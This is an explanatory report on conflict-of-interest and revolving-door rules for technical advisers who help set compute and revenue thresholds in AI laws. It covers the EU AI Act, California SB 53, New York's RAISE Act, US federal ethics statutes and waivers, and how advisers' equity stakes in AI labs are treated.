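# Conflict-of-interest and revolving-door rules for technical advisers on AI thresholds

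## AI thresholds, who advises on them, and what counts as a conflict of interest

An AI threshold is a level set in law or policy above which extra duties apply to an AI model or its developer. Lawmakers usually define it by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Some thresholds also depend on the developer's revenue or on what the model can do. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, and California and New York have since put the same figure into their own laws.

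Few legislators or civil servants can judge where to set an AI threshold, so governments ask people who have built or tested advanced models. Many of those people have worked for a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models), own shares in one, hope to join one, or are paid by a philanthropy that campaigns on AI safety. A conflict of interest is a private interest that could influence, or reasonably appear to influence, how someone performs a public duty. Conflict-of-interest rules specify which of these ties matter and what an adviser who has one must do. Revolving-door rules cover the movement of people between government and the companies it oversees.

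### What a threshold does

Training computation is a crude proxy for danger, but it has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in the state's law, it must prefer thresholds that a developer can apply early, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

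The 2023 federal order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both numbers were placeholders until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, but California and New York later adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January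 2027.

A worked example shows how much hangs on the choice of number. Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying three things: the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable values that training sets), the number of tokens it trains on (word fragments), and six, which is roughly how many operations each parameter needs per token. Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family of 2024:

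6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the European threshold and 36% of the American one. In Europe the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, those duties would no longer apply unless it designated the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. The developer would still have the basic duties for general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

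If New York lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25, the same model would become a "frontier model", and its developer's duties would depend on revenue. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, splits the duties at $500 million a year. A developer with revenue of $300 million would have to publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. At $600 million it would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, register, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The act's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones, apply only to these larger developers. The revenue threshold therefore decides most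 of what the law costs a company, though it gets far less attention than the computation threshold. SB 53 has a similar split. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers above both thresholds must publish a safety framework, while those that reach only the computation threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Both groups must also report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

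Advice about which computation to count can matter as much as advice about where to set the threshold, because it can also determine whether a law covers a model. Both state laws count computation that the developer spends after the original training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs). If the developer in the example spent another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would fall under both laws as they stand.

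### Who decides and who advises

In none of the four main systems does the outside or technical adviser have the last word.

| System | The line | Who can move it | Who advises | Does the advice bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^25 operations | European Commission, subject to veto by the Parliament or the Council | The Commission's own AI Office, a scientific panel of independent experts, and experts from the member states | No |
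| California: SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | State legislature | Department of Technology | No |
| New York: RAISE Act | The same as California's | State legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, though the office writes the implementing rules |
| US federal: order of 2 June 2026 | A level of hacking ability, measured by a classified test | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, and defence officials | No |

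The European arrangement gives experts the most ways to influence regulation. Under Article 51 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), the Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member states objects. A model above the 10^25 figure is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer may argue that it does not, and the Commission may designate a model below the figure that is just as capable or influential. The scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, advises on these classifications and can send the Commission a formal warning about a particular model, called a qualified alert. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. A panel member can thus affect a named company's duties, while a Californian adviser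 can only suggest a new general definition.

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and take input from "academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited comments until 1 June 2026 and warned that it might publish them with the senders' names. The statute leaves the legislature free to ignore the resulting report, though it may not want to, since the department will have done technical work that most legislators could not easily redo.

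New York's office, known as DIGIT, can make rules as well as give advice. Its annual reports, which begin in January 2028, may recommend changes to the act, though only the legislature can rewrite the definitions. The office can also issue rules to implement the act and consider adding reporting requirements, so its staff will shape what a company above the threshold has to do. The office is very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and it had opened registration for developers by mid-November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The companies it oversees pay its running costs. Despite the apparent conflict of interest, a company cannot reward a lenient official by paying more or punish a strict one by paying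 less, because the act fixes the payment as a compulsory share of expenses. Illinois will add another state law, SB 315, in 2027, which *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) lists alongside the other two.

The June 2026 federal order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" instead of setting a numerical threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary on paper, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

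CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finished the framework in August 2026 but had not published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. An outsider can multiply parameters by tokens to check a company's position against California's threshold, but nobody outside government can do the same with a secret test, so the public has to rely more on the good faith of whoever designed it.

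The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was founded as the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025 and called CAISSI by autumn 2026. It mentions the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only as a channel for consulting the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI tests frontier models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no agency or company has a legal duty to heed its findings. The centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. Transformer attributes that decision to a contest among people with influence with the president, including cabinet members, business leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers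 either, though Transformer judges it more influential across its government.

Formal charts of who advises whom can therefore overstate or understate influence. A body with no binding power may in effect write the rule, or its work may go unread while someone with no formal role in setting thresholds has the minister's attention. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Sacks has since moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory group. Ethics rules depend on the post a person holds, so people with more influence may not face stricter rules.

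### What counts as a conflict

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes widely used standards for public administration, sorted conflicts of interest into three kinds in its 2003 guidelines. A conflict is actual when an official's private interest bears on work the official is doing now. It is potential when the interest would clash with duties the official may take on later. It is apparent when outsiders could reasonably suspect improper influence, even though there is none.

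An adviser who owns shares in an AI lab while drafting a recommendation on the computation threshold has an actual conflict of interest. If she holds the same shares while working on school software, the conflict is only potential. An adviser who sold all his shares and left the lab years ago may still have an apparent conflict if his recommendation happens to spare his old employer. None of these conflicts requires bad conduct. The rules are based on a person's position because nobody can reliably inspect motives.

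**Financial interests** are the easiest conflicts to define but also the easiest to misread, because the direction of the bias depends on the company. A lab slightly above the threshold gains if the threshold rises. A lab far above any plausible threshold would have the same duties either way, and might prefer a low threshold that burdens its smaller rivals. An adviser's shares in a lab are therefore a reason for concern, but they don't by themselves show which recommendation to be suspicious of. US criminal law covers financial conflicts only in a "particular matter", meaning government business focused on specific parties or on an identifiable class of persons.

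Past employment can leave an expert with unsold shares, which are a financial interest like any other. It also leaves friendships, habits of thought and sometimes grievances, which are harder to regulate. Future employment may be the most difficult tie to address, because a hope of being hired leaves no record. Rules can cover job offers and negotiations, but an official may soften a recommendation to stay employable without ever having spoken to a recruiter.

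A funding tie is a grant, fellowship or salary that links an expert to a donor with a position on AI policy. The donor usually makes no money when a threshold changes. The need for the next grant might influence the expert, and donors tend to pick people who already agree with them. This selection makes funding ties hard to assess, because an expert can be sincere and still be prominent because a funder chose her.

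An adviser may also have argued in print for years that a threshold of 10^26 is far too high, and opponents will say that she has prejudged the question. Most systems do not treat such opinions as a conflict of interest. She gains at most the satisfaction of being right if her side wins, and anyone can challenge her published arguments. Excluding people with firm views would also tend to exclude those who have thought hardest about the subject. US courts set a very high bar for disqualifying officials over their opinions. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), a federal appeals court held that an official may be barred from rulemaking for prejudgment only on a clear and convincing showing of an "unalterably closed mind". For advisory committees, US law deals with opinion mainly by requiring members to represent a fair balance of points of view.

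There is a decent argument for treating an adviser's intellectual commitments as a conflict of interest. A researcher whose reputation rests on one theory of AI risk may find it harder to drop that theory than to sell some shares, and professional standing can be worth more than a small portfolio. But a rule against such commitments would need a way to tell conviction from stubbornness, and whoever applied it would have opinions about AI too. The workable distinction is between holding a view and being paid by someone who wants it held. Funding ties are hard to classify under this distinction, which is one reason people argue about them so much.

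### Why so few experts are free of ties

A government would have trouble finding many technical advisers with no ties at all. Advisers need to know how labs train their largest models, how efficiency gains change what a given amount of computation can achieve, and which tests reveal dangerous abilities. Much of this knowledge is secret, and people mostly acquire it by working at a lab, since training a model near these thresholds costs more than a university can normally spend. Researchers outside the labs often rely on the labs for access to models, or on philanthropies for salaries.

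CAISI, for example, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. Collin Burns, chosen to direct it in April 2026, came from Anthropic, but the White House removed him after four days. The centre had about $15 million to spend in 2026, $10 million of it from Congress and the rest from a loan spread over two years. Its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. With budgets of that size, a government agency cannot outbid a lab for experienced people or train many of its own. Axios described the planned exit of one senior cyber adviser as a further drain on the administration's technical expertise.

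Excluding advisers who have conflicts of interest has greater drawbacks when few people have the relevant expertise. If an agency has three people who understand a question and excludes two of them, the third person's judgement goes unchecked. The conflicts can still do harm, though officials who are short of experts have an obvious incentive to talk as if they were harmless.

### The remedies, and what capture means

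Conflict-of-interest rules commonly use four remedies. Disclosure means reporting an interest, to an ethics official or to the public, so that others can take it into account. Recusal means taking no part in a decision because of a conflict. Divestment means selling or giving up the holding that causes the conflict. A cooling-off period bars a person from certain work, such as lobbying former colleagues, for a set time after leaving a job. Governments can also grant a waiver, which is official permission to take part in a matter despite a conflict, and they are more tempted to do so when experts are scarce.

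The remedies do not suit every tie equally well. Divestment can remove an adviser's financial stake in a company, but it does nothing about past employment. Disclosure works for almost any tie, but it is the weakest of the four remedies because the reader has to decide what to do with the information. For example, Transformer's article makes the case for a stronger CAISI, mentions an executive at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and notes in parentheses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's primary funder. This makes readers aware of the tie but does not help them judge whether the argument is sound.

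These tools all act on individuals, but the larger fear is capture, an outcome in which public rules are steered toward a particular group's aims and away from the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In AI policy, some critics accuse labs of writing the rules that will govern them, and others accuse safety philanthropies of filling government with their grantees.

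Conflict of interest and capture are easily confused. An adviser with a serious conflict may still give excellent advice, and a process can be captured even when no participant has a conflict, for instance if only one side has the staff to answer a technical consultation. California's list of people to consult names industry and the open-source community but not consumer or safety groups. The list is not exhaustive, so the department may consult those groups anyway, but if it doesn't, no recusal rule would reveal the omission.

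## When US law treats threshold work as a conflict

The main US rule on financial conflicts of interest is section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, enacted in 1962. Under this statute, an executive-branch official commits a crime by working on a particular matter that would affect the official's own finances, or those of certain people and organisations close to the official. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone paid a bribe or that the official gave bad advice. The statute does not apply to members of Congress or to state officials, so California and New York have to regulate their own advisers' conflicts of interest.

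### The elements of section 208

An official breaks the law only by taking part "personally and substantially". The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* includes recommendations and "the rendering of advice", so it covers advisers whose conclusions are not binding. Under the eCFR's *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, one contribution at a critical step can be substantial, while many peripheral ones may not be. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation. She may tell the investigators how many staff they can hire, because that has little to do with the substance of the case. By the same reasoning, an engineer can probably keep the servers running during a model test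 whatever he owns, but cannot help choose the pass mark if he has a financial interest in the result.

The work must also concern a particular matter. Policy focused on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons" qualifies, but broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group, such as a change to how all taxpayers calculate depreciation, does not. A qualifying class can still be large. Safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter, even though there are thousands of trucking companies, because the standards focus on one industry.

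The matter must then have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. The effect is direct if the government's decision has a close causal link to it, and predictable if there is a real possibility of gain or loss, of any size. Because the test concerns the decision's effect on the financial interest, an adviser cannot defend herself by pointing out that her superiors could have ignored her advice.

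Suppose officials are choosing between thresholds of 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and an adviser owns shares in a lab whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The choice has a direct and predictable effect on the lab because it determines whether the lab has to pay for compliance. If the lab's largest model had taken 10^23 operations, any effect would depend on how fast the lab grew, and might be too speculative to count.

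A lab at 10^27 operations is a harder case, because the choice of threshold would affect it only by burdening its smaller rivals. Two examples in the Code of Federal Regulations support different answers. In one, an official who owns a computer company may help judge bids for a library system even though one bidder competes with her company elsewhere, because any effect on her company is indirect and speculative. In the other, a member of a drug advisory committee owns stock in the maker of the only similar drug on the market, which would lose sales if the committee's new drug were approved. He may take part only because his holding falls within an exemption for small shareholdings, which implies that the interest would otherwise disqualify him. Frontier labs are few and compete directly, so they look more like the two drug makers.

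### Whose interests count

An official must treat the interests of certain others as her own: a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation that she serves as an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, and anyone she is negotiating a job with or has already arranged to work for. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview* of the job-seeking rules extends recusal to earlier stages of a job search. An official must normally recuse herself once she sends a company her CV. If her work affects the company only as part of an industry, however, recusal starts when the company replies with interest. An official who is helping to set a general AI threshold can therefore apply to a frontier lab and keep working on the threshold until the lab shows interest.

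A spouse's job does not always create a financial interest. In one eCFR example, the spouse of a Food and Drug Administration employee works for a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. The spouse has a salary but no stock, and approval would not affect the salary or the job, so section 208 does not apply. Many employees of frontier labs are paid partly in equity, so section 208 usually would apply if their spouses advised the government on thresholds.

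The list includes neither former employers nor donors. Someone who sold all her shares when she left a lab has no financial interest in it under section 208. For a year, a separate impartiality rule can keep her out of matters in which the lab is a party, but not out of work on a general threshold. Similarly, a foundation that once funded an adviser's research is not her employer.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Financial Interests of Nonprofit Organizations* (2006) bears on advisers who still work for a nonprofit that campaigns on AI thresholds, or sit on its board. The Justice Department opinion concerned employees of the federal weather and oceans agency who also served on the governing council of the American Meteorological Society, which takes public positions on subjects such as drought and hurricane research. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which interprets the conflict rules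 for federal agencies, thought that an organisation had a financial interest in any matter it was spending money to influence. The Justice Department's lawyers disagreed, concluding that such spending shows an interest in the policy but does not by itself mean that the organisation stands to gain or lose money. They also considered the effect on membership too speculative to count, since a victory might attract new members or persuade existing ones that the work was done.

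This reading helps industry groups as well as campaigners. The Office of Legal Counsel relied partly on a 1970 opinion by William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice, about a federal power commissioner who had accepted a job with a coal producers' association. Rehnquist found that the association had no financial interest in rulings on natural gas, although those rulings could affect how much coal its members sold. So an adviser on the board of an AI safety charity can probably work on a threshold that the charity is campaigning for, and an adviser on the board of a trade association for AI companies may be able to do the same.

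However, the 2006 opinion does not cover organisations paid specifically for their advocacy, so it may not apply to a group with a grant earmarked for a campaign on one threshold. Government grants and contracts also still count as financial interests. If a proposed rule required developers above the threshold to buy outside testing, a nonprofit that sells such tests could expect more business, and its employees would have a conflict.

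### Applying the test to three tasks

The table applies the regulations' general definitions and examples to AI thresholds and does not report official rulings on them. The last column covers special government employees, who are officials appointed to serve up to 130 days in a year. They may keep outside work and are subject to lighter ethics rules.

| Task | Legal category | Closest official example | Adviser with shares in an affected lab | Lab employee on a federal advisory committee, as a special government employee |
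|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on AI policy in general | Broad policy, not a particular matter | Advice on economic growth | May take part | May take part |
| A threshold that catches only a handful of frontier labs | Particular matter of general applicability | A regulation for meat-packing companies | Must recuse, unless an exemption or waiver applies | May take part if the lab is affected only as one of the class, but not if the adviser also owns its stock |
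| A decision that one named model is covered | Particular matter involving specific parties | An application or request for a determination | Must recuse, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Must recuse, unless a waiver applies |

OGE treats a meat-packing regulation as a particular matter even though it applies to anybody who opens a plant. The same reasoning supports the second row, although a computation threshold applies to anybody who trains a large enough model. The case is stronger for frontier labs than for meat packers, since a well-informed official could name nearly all of the labs. A threshold low enough to catch universities, hospitals and small companies in many industries would be closer to broad policy, so the conflict rule may be weakest where a threshold affects the most people.

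A discussion can also become a particular matter partway through. In an example about a foreign invasion, deliberations on the general US response are too broad to be a particular matter, but a discussion of whether to close a specific oil pipeline is focused enough. A meeting about American competitiveness in AI could likewise become a particular matter when somebody proposes a number for a threshold. Advisers with shares would then need to notice the change and leave the room.

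The federal order of June 2026 involves both kinds of particular matter. Deciding how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model" sets a general standard for a small class of developers. When the NSA's director applies that standard to a named model, its developer is a specific party. Most rulemaking is general even if it affects very few companies, but a rule written around identified companies could be treated as involving specific parties.

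The last column of the table reflects an exemption that lets committee members of this kind work on general matters that affect their outside employer, so long as the effect on the employer is not "special or distinct". The Department of Health and Human Services describes it as the most significant exemption for such members. In OGE's example, a chemist at a pharmaceutical company helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company is developing an AIDS vaccine. The exemption would likewise let a frontier lab's employee help recommend a computation threshold.

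The exemption does not cover stock in the employer, so many lab employees would be ruled out unless another exemption or a waiver applied. It also requires that the matter affect the employer only as part of a class. When the class has only five or six members, a proposal can easily affect one of them differently. If a higher threshold would release a single lab from its duties, an employee of that lab could hardly say that the lab met this condition.

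### Six ways to advise

Section 208 applies to people who legally count as federal officers or employees, so whether it covers an expert depends largely on how the agency brings them in.

| Position | Does section 208 apply? | Financial disclosure under federal ethics law |
|---|---|---|
| Regular employee | Yes | Public for senior officials; confidential for many others whose duties create a risk of conflict; none for the rest |
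| Special government employee | Yes, with extra exemptions on advisory committees | Usually confidential; public for those with senior-level pay who serve more than 60 days in a year |
| Representative on an advisory committee | No | None |
| Independent contractor | No | None, though the contract may require it |
| Person on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Yes | Generally the same as for a regular employee in a similar job |
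| Informal adviser | No | None |

Special government employees can also accept a private salary for doing government work, which regular employees generally cannot do. Senator Warren's office (2025) noted this difference in a letter questioning how many days David Sacks had served. Special government employees on advisory committees still have to disclose their interests to the government. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*, committee members file a confidential report every year and should not attend meetings until ethics officials have reviewed it. The public cannot see these reports, which include members' shareholdings.

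A representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or consumers, and is supposed to be partial. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Advisory Committee Members* page, the ethics rules do not cover representatives or independent contractors, although some agencies check representatives' interests anyway. The category makes more sense for a trade association's delegate, whose loyalty is obvious, than for a computer scientist whom an agency chose for her own judgement.

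Agencies have an incentive to blur that distinction, because calling an expert a representative avoids the conflict review. In 2004 Congress's audit office reported that some agencies had done this. *SGEs and Representatives on Federal Advisory* (Glynn 2004) alerted ethics officials across the government to the report. If a committee on AI thresholds lists a lab's chief scientist as a representative, she may be there to give her own opinion rather than to speak for the industry.

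Contractors are subject to somewhat more rules than the table suggests. Procurement law separately covers conflicts at the level of the contracting organisation. A person who works under an agency's daily supervision may also count as an employee, even if hired as a contractor. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Rules for Advisory Committee Members* includes "personal services contractors" among its special government employees.

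The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits, such as think tanks. Ordinary companies, including most frontier labs, cannot lend staff this way. The eCFR counts people on loan as federal employees. They usually remain employees of their home institution too, so section 208 treats the institution's financial interests as their own. A professor on loan to CAISI, for example, normally could not help decide on a testing contract for her own university.

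Informal advisers are the hardest to classify. A lab executive who telephones an official or dines with the president holds no federal post, so section 208 does not apply to him, however much influence he has. In a 1977 opinion about a man who regularly advised the president, the Justice Department limited how far an outsider can go without an appointment. The man's general advice did not make him an official, but he had also begun to run meetings of government staff and coordinate their work on one subject, and for that he needed an appointment, at least as a special government employee.

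### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act adds

Section 208 applies to advisers individually, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates the committee as a whole. The Act requires a committee to have a charter, announce its meetings in advance, hold most of them in public and let people see its papers. According to ACUS's *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), it also calls for a membership that is "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and for advice free of inappropriate influence from special interests or from the official who appointed the members. The Code of Federal Regulations' *How Are Advisory Committees Managed?* makes agencies responsible for procedures to protect that independence and for reviewing members' interests and affiliations.

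The balance requirement covers problems that section 208 misses. A committee made up entirely of researchers with grants from one philanthropy, or entirely of former lab employees who had sold their shares, might include nobody with a financial conflict but could still be criticized as unbalanced. The requirement is difficult to enforce because courts have disagreed about whether they can judge what a fair balance is.

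Several kinds of body fall outside the act:

- A group made up wholly of federal officials or employees. The officials whom the June 2026 order tells the NSA's director to consult are an example.
- People who give advice as individuals. An agency can hold ten separate meetings with ten lab scientists, or even put them in one room, if it doesn't ask for a collective recommendation.
- A group in which outsiders attend but have no vote or veto. A federal appeals court adopted this reading in 2005, in a case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force.
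- A subcommittee that reports only to a parent committee, which can debate its work in public before passing it on.
- A private body that the government neither set up nor controls. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover the American Bar Association committee that assessed possible judges for the Justice Department.

Congress can also exempt a body from the act by statute, but a body may wrongly assume it is exempt. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission met mostly in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the act applied to the commission.

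An agency that avoids the act doesn't have to hold public meetings, but it loses some flexibility in handling advisers' conflicts of interest. The exemption for an adviser's outside employer and the more generous of the two individual waivers are available only for committees under the act. A lab employee might therefore be able to help set a threshold on a formal public committee, yet commit a crime by giving the agency the same advice in private as a special government employee.

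### When the government can waive the rule

Section 208(b) provides three main ways to let a conflicted official take part. The first is a general exemption, which OGE can issue for interests it considers too remote or trivial to matter, including small holdings of publicly traded shares. The other two are individual waivers, which an official must have in writing before starting work on the matter.

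Any employee can receive a waiver under section 208(b)(1) if the official who appointed them finds, after full disclosure, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the official cannot base this finding on testimonials to the employee's good character. Relevant factors include the type and value of the interest, its share of the employee's assets, and how much discretion the employee would have. Considering the share of assets can favour the very rich, because a $20 million stake is 40% of a $50 million fortune but only 2% of a $1 billion one. The official may also weigh the dollar value, but does not have to treat it as decisive. The White House used this kind of reasoning when it waived the rule for Sacks's cryptocurrency investments, according to a letter from the committee's senior Democrat (Senate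 Banking Committee, 2025).

Waivers under section 208(b)(3) are only for special government employees who serve on, or are being considered for, committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The appointing official reviews the person's disclosure report and certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. An expert who is hard enough to replace can therefore receive a waiver despite a large financial interest. Officials may consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and whether they could find someone similar without the conflict. Few people understand frontier training, so an agency could argue that many lab scientists are hard to replace. A careful agency would first show that it had looked for someone else.

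The official who grants the waiver is often the one who wanted to hire the expert. The president has delegated this power to the White House Counsel for committees that the president sets up. Agencies must consult the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) when practicable and send it a copy of the waiver, but OGE cannot veto it. Members of the public can request a copy from the agency, which may redact some details.

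### California's rules

California's Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions in SB 53, is subject to the state's Political Reform Act of 1974. The act bars public officials from making, taking part in making, or using their position to influence a government decision in which they have a financial interest. It applies only if the decision would have a reasonably foreseeable and material effect on that interest that differs from its effect on the public generally. A threshold that covers a few frontier labs would probably meet the last condition.

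The relevant interests include an investment of $2,000 or more in a business, a job or management position in one, and any source that has paid the official $500 or more in the past 12 months. The act also bars officials from decisions that directly relate to a prospective employer with whom they are negotiating. The 12-month rule may not cover people who have just left a lab, because the state's regulations generally exclude salary earned from a former employer before taking office if the person had no expectation of returning. A philanthropy that pays an adviser can count as a source of income, but the payment creates a conflict only if the decision would have a material financial effect on the philanthropy itself.

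It is unclear how the act applies to a report that the legislature may ignore. Under the regulations, an official who makes a recommendation takes part in a decision unless someone else does a significant review of its substance first. Legislators could do that review or adopt the department's number without much scrutiny. The ban on using an official position to influence a decision might apply either way. The safest course for an employee with a stake in a lab is to stay off the report or ask the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the act, for advice.

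Disclosure is more open than in the federal system. Employees whose posts are designated in the department's conflict-of-interest code must file a Statement of Economic Interests (Form 700), which anyone may inspect without giving a name or a reason. Consultants must also file if they make decisions for the department or do much the same work as a designated employee. Disclosure categories vary by post, and a category written for people who buy computer equipment may not cover shares in an AI developer. Unpaid members of a purely advisory board generally do not file unless officials have regularly adopted the board's recommendations without significant changes over a long period. Labs and safety groups that only send the department comments do not file either.

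## Shares and investment stakes in AI companies

Section 208 sets no minimum size for a financial interest, so a single share in a frontier lab can disqualify an adviser unless an exemption or a waiver applies. The exemptions for small shareholdings cover only listed shares. They usually allow an adviser with $24,000 of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, to help set a general AI threshold, but they don't cover even $100 of stock in OpenAI, which is still private.

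### How each kind of stake counts

Frontier labs usually pay their staff partly in equity, and people in the industry often invest in each other's companies, so an adviser may hold several kinds of stake at once.

| Stake | When it can create a conflict | Exemption for small holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Shares listed on a US exchange | While the adviser holds them | Yes, up to the limits below |
| Shares in a private company | While the adviser holds them | None, whatever their value |
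| Stock options | From the day the adviser receives them, even if they have not vested | None, until the adviser uses them to buy listed shares |
| Restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date) | From the day the adviser receives them, even if they have not vested | None, until they turn into listed shares |
| Interest in a venture capital fund | While the fund holds an affected company | None for an ordinary private fund |
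| Broad index fund | Not in practice | Exempt at any value if the fund is diversified |
| Fund that concentrates on one sector | When the affected company is in that sector | Up to $50,000 across all such funds |
| A lab's bonds | When a decision could affect repayment or the bond's resale value | Yes, if the bonds are publicly traded |
| Short position (a bet that a share will fall) | Until the adviser closes it | None |

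Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), a matter that directly and predictably affects a company counts as affecting its shareholders too. An adviser who owns shares in a $3 trillion company therefore has an interest in a rule that would cost the company $1 million to comply with, even if the share price would not move. The guide generally extends an interest in a parent company to matters that affect its subsidiaries. For instance, an Alphabet shareholder has an interest in a decision about Google DeepMind, even though nobody can buy DeepMind shares.

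It is less clear when a minority investment creates a conflict. Amazon has put billions of dollars into Anthropic, but Anthropic is not its subsidiary. An adviser with Amazon shares would have a conflict in a decision about Anthropic only if the decision directly and predictably affected Amazon. An order that stopped Anthropic from selling its best model might do so, but it is harder to argue that a new reporting duty would.

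Employees who leave a lab usually forfeit any unvested equity. According to a companion guide on corporate employment from the Office of Government Ethics, the forfeited awards no longer create a conflict. A special government employee who keeps a job at the lab also keeps the unvested awards, all of which still create a conflict.

A lab can remove a departing employee's conflict of interest by letting her share awards vest early, so that she can sell the shares before she starts advising. This can look like a reward for entering government. If the shares vest after she starts, the payment may break the law against private top-ups to a federal salary. Whether the shares vest before or after she starts, early vesting worth more than $10,000 may bar her for two years from matters in which the lab is a party, though not from advising on a general threshold. Neither problem normally arises if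 the lab has a standing policy of early vesting for everyone who leaves.

Venture capital funds are more complicated because each one may hold dozens of companies. The Office of Government Ethics explains in its guidance on private investment funds that an investor in a fund generally has an interest in whatever the fund owns. Section 208 applies only to interests that the official knows about, which may protect a passive investor who never sees the fund's portfolio but is unlikely to protect a partner who chose the investments. A partner also usually receives a share of the fund's profits, and may have to count the firm's financial interests as hers while she works there.

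Index funds cause the least trouble. An adviser with a million dollars in a fund that tracks the whole American stock market can work on any AI threshold, even though the fund may hold every listed AI company. A fund that invests only in AI companies would probably count as a sector fund. Under *5 C.F.R. Subpart B*, an official may take part in a matter affecting companies in that sector only if her sector funds are worth no more than $50,000 in total. An adviser who wants to keep some exposure to AI can therefore sell her lab shares and buy a broad fund.

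### The limits for listed shares

The limits are in section 2640.202 of the ethics regulations. They are lower for decisions about named companies than for general rules.

| Type of work | Most that an official can hold in listed shares |
|---|---|
| Matter involving specific parties | $15,000 in total across the parties |
| The same matter, if the official also owns shares in other companies it affects | $25,000 in total, of which no more than $15,000 may be in the parties |
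| Matter of general applicability, such as a rule | $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them |

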